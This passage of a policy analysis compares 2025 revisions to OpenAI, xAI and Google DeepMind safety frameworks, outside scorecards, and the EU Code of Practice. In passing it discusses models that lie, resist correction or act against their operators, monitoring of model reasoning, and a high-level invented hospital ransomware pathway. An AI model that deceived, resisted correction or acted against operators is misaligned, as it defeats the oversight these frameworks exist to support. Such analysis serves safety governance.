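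OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold became more exact in one respect and looser in others. In version 2, a model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, that enables people with a basic technical background to create known threats. The fixed date is an improvement, as were Google DeepMind's dated baselines in February. However, OpenAI removed its example of an introductory undergraduate biology course, which had helped testers decide whom to recruit. It also removed the provision that a model is High if it helps an expert develop a weak but novel threat. A model that enabled anyone to create a known weapon was Critical in the 2023 version but is only High in version 2.

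In cybersecurity, OpenAI replaced "high-value exploits against hardened targets" with automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The new threshold is probably lower and therefore more protective, but testers now have to decide what "reasonably" and "relevant" mean. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the cyber one, because cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching High triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

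OpenAI was most exact about AI self-improvement, which it separated from the old autonomy category. A model counts as High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It counts as Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that equivalent progress took 20 weeks in 2024.

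OpenAI's new Critical threshold for AI self-improvement has a baseline, a quantity and a duration, but it triggers late, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's models would have advanced about three generations, or more than a year of progress at the 2024 pace, before the indicator showed that development should have stopped. The threshold is also higher than the one it replaced. In 2023, OpenAI's example of Critical was a model that, on its own, found and validated a single doubling of computing efficiency.

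OpenAI listed twelve changes in an appendix and gave reasons for several. Mowshowitz warns, "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog," because it is incomplete. Zhu counted 42 changes that altered what a commitment requires, and judged that a reader of OpenAI's account could fully identify 18 of them. Of the 42 changes, 30 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and two strengthened one. The appendix omits, for example, a footnote under which smaller or adapted versions of a model below High ordinarily need no further safety measures. Zhu's count covers commitments of every kind, including those on disclosure and outside access, so it does not measure how specific the threat models are.

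### xAI's refusal rates and its weapons pathway

The framework xAI published on 20 August no longer sets limits on what its models can do. It still lists four benchmarks of dangerous biological, chemical and hacking ability, but drops the placeholder cut-offs in the February draft.

xAI now releases a model if it meets two criteria. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry, which xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, the benchmark that pressures it to lie, a limit that the draft had already offered as an example. xAI dropped the draft's other proposed limits for loss of control, which concerned whether a model values power or resists correction.

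Both criteria are exact and an outsider could copy them, but neither measures a dangerous capability. The answer rate shows how often the model refuses. A model passes if it answers four in a hundred restricted questions, even if those four together cover the step that an attacker finds hardest. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, argues in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the honesty benchmark "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A model could pass while lying 40 percent of the time, and a model that rarely lies in short test conversations might still act against its operators when it has access to real systems.

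xAI's account of biological and chemical weapons became more specific. Where the draft had no steps, the August version sets out five critical ones at which xAI withholds detailed help, and the company identified them with experts from SecureBio, the research organisation RAND, the American standards agency NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. Filters watch conversations for content that matches these steps and block the answer. Steps were the element that developers had most often left empty in February. xAI also connects the steps to a safeguard, which makes the threat model useful to anyone checking whether the filters cover it.

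The rest of xAI's threat model changed little. It still did not describe the attacker, and its figures for harm stayed the same. For cyberattacks, xAI had not yet identified steps it could enforce. It relied on its general policy of refusing criminal requests, because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional. xAI described exact scenarios for loss of control as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

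xAI published no explanation of the revision. Zhu counted 34 changes, of which 17 weakened a commitment and 10 strengthened one. Stelling and colleagues found that a commitment to have outside teams attack the safeguards had disappeared, and that "would" had become "may" in several places, including the promise to alert law enforcement immediately to an imminent threat.

### Google DeepMind's sharpened definitions

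Google DeepMind published version 3.0 on 22 September. The table compares its thresholds with those of version 2.0.

| Danger | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Significant help with scientific protocols for a low-resourced actor, who becomes much more able to cause a mass casualty event | "Uplift in reference scenarios" for low to medium resourced actors, adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
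| Cyberattacks on weak targets | Drastically cheaper attacks on organisations with limited security | No separate threshold |
| High-impact cyberattacks | Costs or resources cut by a factor of ten or more, compared with the AI tools of 2024 | "Sufficient uplift" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Faster AI research | A model "can or has been used" to speed up progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | A model "has been used" to speed up progress substantially from "historical rates" |
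| Automated AI research | Automates the whole research process at a competitive cost | Automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts", adding expected harm "at severe scale" |

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the revision in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. The claim is reasonable if "sharpened" means that the company narrowed its attention to the gravest cases, since expected harm at severe scale is a demanding condition and attacks on weakly secured organisations no longer have their own threshold. If it means that the definitions became more exact, most of the table contradicts it. Stelling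 and colleagues recorded a loss of precision in the new definitions for CBRN, cybersecurity and AI research, and lowered the company's scores as a result. Zhu noted that the revision also removed the doubling from the AI research threshold.

The loss of specificity is clearest for weapons. An outsider could have used the February wording to design a study in which people with few resources work on scientific protocols with and without a model. To do the same with the September wording, they would need the reference scenarios. Google DeepMind wrote that it had developed "specific scenarios" for each area of risk, but it published none of them. Its internal threat model may well have become more specific while the published one became less so.

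"Expected harm" also moves the definition from a capability threshold towards a risk threshold, because it combines how likely a harm is with how large it would be. The definition doesn't put a number on that risk. Testers can observe whether a model helps with a protocol, but to assess "additional expected harm at severe scale" they would first have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

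The AI research threshold lost its example of a doubling and also became narrower. In February it covered any model that could speed up progress, but the September wording covers only models that someone has already used to do so. Like OpenAI's lagging indicator, the threshold is now met only once an acceleration is under way.

Some elements improved. All the misuse thresholds now share the same baseline, a world without generative AI. The February cyber threshold had measured help relative to the AI tools of 2024, so it ignored the help those tools already gave. The CBRN threshold now also covers actors with moderate resources. The threshold for automated research is easier to picture because it refers to a Google team, a definite group with a known cost, though it is unclear whether "any team" means one team or all of them.

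Manipulation is the only entirely new danger in the framework, and the company marked it as exploratory. The framework does not specify which contexts count as high-stakes, so a tester would not know whether to study elections, financial decisions or something else. OpenAI had removed the nearest equivalent from its own framework five months earlier.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind kept the wording of the two existing misalignment levels almost unchanged but called them illustrative. It also changed its description of automatic monitoring of a model's reasoning at the lower level from "an effective mitigation" in February to "one possible mitigation" in September. The new version added a misalignment risk within AI research. A model that does much of a company's research might act on its own in ways its operators do not want, so Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews beyond public releases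 to include large-scale use inside the company.

### What the companies learned from testing

Both companies that explained their revisions credited experience. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cites the company's own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field. Flynn and colleagues mention evolving best practice and lessons from applying earlier versions.

The best evidence for this explanation is changes that would occur only to someone who had used a framework. OpenAI deleted two levels that had never affected a decision. It also abandoned what it called the "flawed approach" of measuring safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, where a low score may show only that the model refuses. xAI's February cut-offs depended on the same approach, and xAI had dropped them by August without giving a reason.

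Learning from experience explains the thresholds for biological weapons less well. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that added safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive biological tests. Companies therefore had more practical experience with this danger than with any other, which might have led them to write their most exact thresholds for it. But OpenAI replaced one kind of detail with another, and Google DeepMind removed detail.

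The companies may have loosened their wording because they learned that exact thresholds are hard to apply. A test result rarely settles whether a real attacker would succeed, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both wrote in 2025 that their decisions involve judgement as well as scores. A company that had learned this would want wording that leaves room for judgement, and might keep its detailed scenarios private to avoid guiding attackers. But a company that simply wanted fewer constraints would write the same text, and readers cannot tell the two motives apart without a published reason for each change.

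### Clauses that depend on rivals

Competition affected the frameworks more visibly, but mostly their safeguards. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

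Google DeepMind's version 3.0 has a looser clause. When the company decides whether a model that has crossed a misuse threshold is safe to release, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if rivals offer similar abilities with few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The company did not promise to announce such a decision or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Stelling and colleagues list this clause as new, and it is new for release decisions. But Google DeepMind had already written in version 2.0 that it might relax its recommended security for a model no more capable than widely available ones. It had also written that its adoption of the whole framework "may depend" on whether others adopted similar protections, a statement that version 3.0 omits.

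According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum argued in 2025 that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. There is also a safety argument against fixed thresholds. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, holding back a second model protects nobody, and the careful developer loses customers and influence to the careless one.

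Critics reply that the companies' own choices set the baseline. Stelling and colleagues cite the worry that when one developer lowers its standards, it lowers the baseline for the others, so all their standards can decline while each developer adds only a little risk. Meta's rule that a model must "uniquely enable" a scenario has the same effect, and Anthropic's framework had a comparable clause. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because the promise sets no minimum margin.

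Which side is right depends largely on the danger. The industry's argument is strongest where an attacker can freely substitute one model for another. It is weaker where an attacker can combine models with different strengths, and it hardly applies to a model that escapes its developer's control, since a rival's lax safeguards don't make that model safer. Google DeepMind's text partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' safeguards among the factors for releasing a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, but not for deploying one that has crossed an AI research threshold. However, the company may take rivals' security into account in both cases when deciding how to protect the weights.

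Competition explains the wording of the thresholds less well. It gives every company a reason to avoid exact limits that might bind it, which fits Google DeepMind's removal of the doubling and the factor of ten. But OpenAI faced the same rivals and published a fivefold figure in the same field. That figure is high enough to leave OpenAI a good deal of room, so competition may have affected where it set the threshold more than whether the threshold was exact.

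### Anticipation of the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice was the only upcoming rule that developers could already read in detail. METR based an example framework mainly on the Code's third draft, published in March 2025. The example covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework in September, which then covered all four. The revised framework also uses "systemic risk", the EU's legal term, and "risk acceptance criteria", a phrase from the Code. xAI adopted "risk acceptance criteria" in August, after referring to thresholds in its February draft.

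The order of events and the shared vocabulary make the Code a likely influence on which dangers Google DeepMind covered, though the company did not mention it as a reason. Flynn and colleagues connect the manipulation threshold to their own research on how generative AI manipulates people. Both accounts could be true, since the research may have made it possible to write such a threshold and the Code may have made it useful to have one.

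The Code is a poor explanation for the lost detail, because the EU was asking for more thorough risk analysis. An approaching legal duty could still have led companies to remove detail indirectly. Once a regulator can hold a company to its published framework, a breach is easier to prove against an exact threshold such as "2x" than against a word like "substantially". This explanation fits the timing, but it is a guess, since no developer has given it as a reason.

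OpenAI's revision is the main evidence against a strong effect from the EU draft. The company removed persuasion from its framework five weeks after the EU published the draft, which named harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. It did so even though it expected to sell its models in Europe and listed "relevant legal and policy mandates" among the things it considers when choosing which risks to track.

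## Scorecards and framework comparisons, 2024 to 2026

Outside organisations were comparing the frameworks and publishing their findings before any regulator could enforce a framework. Some only described the documents, while others graded them, hoping that a poor mark would push a company to write a better one.

### Comparisons without grades

METR published its first comparison, *Common Elements*, in August 2024. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers twelve frameworks and records which of nine elements each one contains. All twelve describe safeguards on release, and eleven describe how the company will protect a model's weights. Nine set capability thresholds. Only seven explain how testers will draw out a model's full abilities. Tests that fail to do this can miss a danger that a determined user would find.

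METR also lists the dangers that each framework covers. Google DeepMind has the longest list, with five: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Meta and G42 have two each. But Meta's threat models are more specific than Google DeepMind's. Meta divides its two areas into eight scenarios, most of which describe an attacker and a task, while Google DeepMind had just replaced its weapons threshold with a reference to scenarios it has not published.

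Yes-or-no entries can also mislead. METR counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, although xAI had dropped its limits on capability in August 2025. METR compensates by quoting the thresholds at length, so readers can check the wording.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, has surveyed the frameworks' practices without grading them. The Frontier Model Forum has published similar briefs, but it represents the developers and so has a reason not to rank its members.

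Comparisons can also supply wording for company frameworks. In August, METR (2025) updated its example framework, drawing mainly on the final EU Code and secondarily on *Common Elements*. It released the example into the public domain, so any company may copy it, but there is no public sign that one has.

### From a rubric to published grades

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed grading the frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, made concrete by 21 indicators. Only four companies had published one at the time. Threat models come mainly under "credibility", or how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. Graders ask whether good evidence supports the company's choice of threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards, and whether a clear causal path connects them to lower risk. A separate criterion,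 "transparency", covers whether outsiders can understand the commitments. Specificity therefore has no grade of its own, and a well-evidenced threat model might score well on credibility even if outsiders could not test it.

Alaga and colleagues gave sample grades for five unnamed frameworks and did not grade any real company. They warned that graders might disagree because many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that the six grades might be hard to tell apart. They still argued for grading, on the grounds that many AI companies want to look responsible and might improve a framework after a poor grade, especially if the grade was public and people saw it as legitimate.

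SaferAI published the first edition of its ratings the next month. Time reported that SaferAI graded six companies from 0 to 5. Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", Meta and Mistral "very weak", and xAI scored 0. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* found that none of the three frameworks that existed before Seoul defined a risk tolerance (how much risk the company will accept), estimated risks even roughly in numbers, or had a systematic process for identifying them.

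The broadest index is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its fourth edition (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and gave letter grades in the domains they knew. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within a domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

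In that edition Anthropic received a B- for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Reviewers called Anthropic's framework the most detailed, citing its definitions, thresholds and threat modelling. They praised Meta's threat modelling in general but found it inadequate for chemical and biological risks. They complained that thresholds in all the frameworks were rarely quantitative, leaving it unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud had no framework, yet each received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

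### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

The study by Stelling and colleagues, the most detailed assessment of the frameworks' text, scores the twelve frameworks on METR's list against 65 weighted criteria. SaferAI had already used 65 criteria and a percentage scale in the second edition of its ratings, in July 2025. Semafor covered that edition in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI last updated the ratings in July 2026.

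The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the researchers deliberately set a standard above current practice in AI. They divided the criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention, 10 percent on one it barely acknowledges, and 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent as the detail and quality of the commitment increase. Saying that the company "may" do something scores lower than saying that it will. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the results for consistency.

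| Developer | Identifying risks (%) | Analysing and evaluating risks (%) | Treating risks (%) | Governance (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
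| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best practices combined | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

The last row shows what a framework would score if it combined the highest-scoring provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median, which suggests that most companies could improve a good deal by adopting provisions others have already written. Governance could rise from a median of 20 percent to 75 percent, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and auditors whose practices AI companies can borrow. But analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds, would reach only 39 percent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods it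 needs may not exist yet.

Threat models fall mostly under risk modelling, one component of identifying risks. Meta scored highest, at 41 percent, for describing eight scenarios and the abilities each would require. xAI followed with 31 percent, for listing five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. The other ten companies scored between 4 and 29 percent.

No company published a probability or severity for any of its threat models. Cohere rates both, but only for its list of business harms. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to produce a risk score, though it does not appear to apply the formula to particular scenarios.

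Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on quantitative thresholds, mostly because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which specifies a fivefold acceleration, was singled out as an exception.

### How far to trust a score

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company with careful internal practices scores badly if its document is thin, and one that breaks its written promises may still score well. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report of test results, after committing in its framework to share those results.

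They also acknowledge that they scored whether a process was present and could not judge its quality. So a company can earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

Assessors can also disagree about which criterion a commitment falls under. According to the study, no company sets a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a refusal rate above 99 percent, but xAI's 1-in-20 limit on answers to restricted questions looks like one. The researchers may have counted it as a risk threshold instead.

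The scorers' judgement can change a company's score considerably. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) listed scores for five companies on SaferAI's criteria. Coverage of known risks counted for 40 percent of the score and the search for unknown risks for 20 percent, which leaves 40 percent for risk modelling. Meta scored 33 percent overall, 13 percent on known risks and zero on unknown ones, so it must have scored about 70 percent on risk modelling. In the later study by Stelling and colleagues, it scored 41 percent. That study names only xAI and Google DeepMind as having revised their frameworks during the analysis, so Meta's fall of almost 30 points must have come from a stricter reading or a changed checklist.

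By the same calculation, xAI's score on risk modelling rose from roughly 0 to 31 percent, which reflects the five steps xAI added in August. Meta's score fell by about as much, so the scores alone don't show which company rewrote its threat model.

A company that covers more dangers but describes them less exactly can also keep the same total score. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent in July 2025 and 20 percent again after its September revision. The revision added manipulation as a risk, and the company's mark for covering known risks rose from 25 to 43 percent, but the researchers marked it down for vaguer thresholds. Some of the rise may be due to drift in the scoring, since OpenAI's mark on the same criterion went from 50 to 63 percent with no new framework.

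The first SaferAI ratings are also a poor baseline for measuring progress. Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5 (44 percent) in 2024 to 35 percent in July 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because SaferAI reviewed all of a company's public documents in 2024, including research papers, and has since reviewed only the frameworks.

### Why the rankings disagree

Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind. The winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, and the gap was narrower in the summer 2026 edition.

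| Developer | SaferAI study, total | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since other scorecards also count safety research and model cards. This explanation fits AI Lab Watch well. Zach Stein-Perlman's project, last updated in September 2025, tracks technical safety research among other things and gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Scope also helps explain the institute's overall grades.

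Scope explains much less of the table, because the Future of Life Institute intends its frameworks grade to cover only published frameworks and bases it partly on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The remaining differences come from how the graders weighed that evidence. SaferAI marks down discretionary wording criterion by criterion, and Google DeepMind uses a lot of it, such as saying it may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary". The institute's reviewers could decide that one strength mattered more than many hedges, and they credited Google DeepMind for matching its security measures to levels defined by RAND. They also knew the companies by reputation and had the evidence for other domains in front of them, which is hard to ignore. Z.ai received credit for having a safety team, so the grades reflected more than framework text.

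Both scorecards rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but the institute's reviewers worked partly from material that SaferAI had given them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two assessments were independent.

### Whether developers responded

G42 is the clearest case of direct influence. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which it then scored. G42 came third of the twelve with 24 percent, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its best marks were for governance and security, with 90 percent for its security targets, risk committee, annual external audits and channel for anonymous staff reports.

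G42's threat models were little better than the rest. Its scores for identifying and analysing risks are each one point above the median, and its biological threshold specifies only two of the six elements, the actor and the help from the model. Since G42 worked with its grader and still wrote an ordinary threat model, scorecards are unlikely to have had a stronger effect on threat models elsewhere. SaferAI's explanation for the low scores on risk analysis may apply here, since an adviser can supply a ready-made audit clause but not a method that nobody has developed.

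xAI is the next most plausible case. It scored next to nothing for risk modelling in July 2025 and published its five steps about a month later. The timing fits, and the steps are what SaferAI's criteria ask for. However, xAI credited other organisations for help in identifying them. In the same revision it dropped its commitment to outside testing of its safeguards, which cost it marks, and its total fell from 18 to 16 percent. A company writing for the grader would have kept that commitment.

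OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in ways that went against what the graders wanted. SaferAI criticized frameworks in 2024 for lacking a systematic way to identify risks, and in April 2025 OpenAI deleted its process for finding unknown ones. Google DeepMind removed two numerical examples from its thresholds two months after SaferAI's July ratings. Neither company cited a scorecard as a reason for its revision. G42 is the only developer known to have credited a scorecard with a change to its framework.

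Scorecards have had more success in getting companies to answer questions. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. In 2026, five of nine companies answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. xAI stopped answering that year. The answers give outsiders new information, including on whistleblowing, but the institute publishes them in an appendix to its index, and they do not commit the companies to anything in their frameworks.

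The institute describes the lack of quantitative thresholds as a weakness that has persisted since earlier editions. It also notes that companies published fuller frameworks in 2026 as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This timing makes the law a more likely cause of the change than the grades.

Companies seem slow to respond publicly even to outside findings more serious than a complaint about wording. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations on how models behaved in tests. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 percent) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. The study counts only responses that the company attributed to the finding, so it misses quiet fixes.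 Companies may also have changed their frameworks because of scorecards without saying so, which makes the lack of credit weak evidence that scorecards had no effect. The 2025 revisions are stronger evidence, because the companies removed things that the graders rewarded.

### Exact wording and actual testing

A grader who reads only a framework's text can reward precise wording that has no effect on what the developer does. Naver scored 90 percent for evaluation frequency because it specified testing its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. But METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's framework, so Naver may run the tests on schedule without any stated result that would oblige it to act. OpenAI's fivefold threshold for self-improvement earned praise for its numbers, though OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. Meta earned 75 percent for describing the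 outcomes it will not tolerate, but these descriptions may seldom restrict it because its rule requires that a model "uniquely enable" a scenario.

Thresholds for biological weapons have the same problem. The most direct way to test them is a controlled uplift trial, but the Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that no company had run one on the flagship model the institute assessed. A year earlier, a reviewer for the summer 2025 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* wrote that the reasoning linking a test to the risk it is meant to measure was "usually absent". A developer could raise its score by adding an attacker's education, a dated baseline and a number of deaths to its threshold, without changing the exam questions it gives the model.

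Expert panels are better placed to notice this. The institute's reviewers gave xAI some credit for its threat modelling but called its thresholds "effectively non-binding", because nothing in the framework ties a release decision to crossing one. However, nobody can reproduce that judgement, and the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. SaferAI publishes its reasons for every mark, more than 100,000 words in all, so a company can dispute a particular score.

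Precise wording can be useful even when it does not bind the company. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the example cut-offs for hacking in xAI's February draft. The cut-offs were placeholders, so xAI had not broken a promise, but the comparison was possible only because xAI had published them.

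## The EU Code of Practice and its risk scenarios

SaferAI and the other graders could assess only what developers chose to publish. The AI Office, the department of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, can also read documents that developers keep private. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to assess and limit the systemic risks of their most capable models, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act presumes that a model poses these risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

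The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives companies one way to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, with a statement by the independent experts who chaired the drafting. They wrote that part assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would need it. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Those that sign can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). However, the drafters' statement of objectives, available in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, says that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

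### From a named risk to a decision

Signatories must assess four "specified systemic risks", listed in Appendix 1.4, whatever their own analysis finds: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 2.1, they also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on past incidents, similar models and any information from the AI Office. They then decide which of these are systemic, considering for example how quickly a harm could spread and whether it could be reversed.

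Measure 2.2, the one-sentence rule on scenarios, requires signatories to develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk they have identified, in appropriate number and detail. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario as a scenario "in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". Signatories do not have to include any of the six elements of a specific threat model, such as the attacker, the steps of an attack or a figure for the damage.

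The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A recital adds that signatories will often have to match at least the state of the art, so the standard should rise as the best developers improve. The drafters also had good reason not to specify in 2025 what a scenario must contain, since developers still disagreed about how to describe most of these dangers.

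The chapter describes people who might steal a model in far more detail than people who might use one to build a weapon. The glossary defines the outside attackers whom signatories must guard against as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. A tester could hire a team of that size to try to break in.

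Under Measure 3.3, signatories must then build on their scenarios through risk modelling, using state-of-the-art methods. According to the glossary, risk modelling aims at "specifying pathways" by which a risk could materialise, and the Code treats it as equivalent to threat modelling. Signatories also test the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can give the estimate as a range of percentages and euros, but a word such as "moderate" is enough.

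Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define systemic risk tiers for each specified risk, which are the levels they use to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. The tiers must be "measurable" and based on what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must justify the tiers and leave a safety margin, and they may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. A developer whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to write a new one, which gives it a regular reason to revise its framework.

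The word "measurable" puts more pressure on companies to be specific than anything else in the chapter. Microsoft's "meaningful uplift" and Google DeepMind's "expected harm at severe scale" would be hard to defend as measurable unless the companies had defined them further elsewhere. The duty to justify the tiers also addresses Karnofsky's complaint that developers had not explained their thresholds.

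### A hospital attack taken through the steps

In an invented example of how the measures fit together, a developer starts with cyber offence, which in Appendix 1.4 covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. In its scenario, three criminals with ordinary programming skills and €20,000 use the model to break into the networks of 40 hospitals, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. The hospitals cancel operations, some patients die, and the damage reaches €500 million.

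To model the risk, the developer divides the attack into steps: finding a flaw in software that the hospitals share, writing code to exploit it, entering the networks, spreading through them and locking the files. Suppose its review of past attacks suggests that such criminals could buy most of the tools they need but would get stuck writing the exploit. The developer then builds a copy of a hospital network and recruits people with similar skills to attack it, some with the model and some without.

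It then sets tiers by how often people with the model succeed. Tier 1 starts at 5 percent, tier 2 at 20 percent and tier 3 at 60 percent. The control group never succeeds, while the group with the model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts, or 15 percent, which puts the model in tier 1. But with only 20 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 percent, so the true rate could well be in tier 2. The safety margin exists for this kind of uncertainty, and a careful developer would treat the model as tier 2 and put that tier's safeguards in place before release.

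A less careful developer could write "criminals use the model to attack critical infrastructure", run a standard set of hacking exercises and set the next tier to begin when the model solves 80 percent of them. That tier would be measurable too. The AI Office could object that the scenario is too thin to support the choice of exercises or the 80 percent threshold, but its objection would depend on the word "appropriate".

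### What the AI Office receives

Signatories write two kinds of document. One is the framework, which covers all their models and which they must share unredacted with the AI Office within five business days of approving it. Under Measure 1.1, it contains only a "high-level description" of how the company assesses and limits risk, plus some required items. These include the tiers and the reasons for them, the safeguards planned for each tier, and estimates of when the company expects a model to exceed the highest tier it has reached so far, but they do not include scenarios.

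The other document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory files when it puts a model on the market. Measure 7.3, which lists the report's contents, doesn't mention scenarios by name either. But signatories must describe the results of their risk modelling, which has to build on the scenarios, and include any information relevant to understanding those results. That would be hard to do without at least outlining the scenarios. Signatories must also report their risk estimates, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The AI Office may let a company file the full report up to 15 business days late if the company immediately submits its reasons for going ahead with the release.

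The table shows where each element of a threat model would appear if a signatory did what the chapter asks and no more.

| Element | What signatories must write | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Nothing fixed; Appendix 1.4 refers to "malicious actors" | Model report, if the scenario has one |
| Help from the model | The capabilities that define each tier | Framework |
| Steps | Results of modelling the pathways to harm | Model report |
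| Size of harm | An estimate of severity, in words or numbers | Model report |
| Baseline | Comparison of scores with human baselines, "where applicable" | Model report |
| Test result | Measurable tiers, and the model's scores | Framework for the tiers, model report for the scores |

### What the public sees

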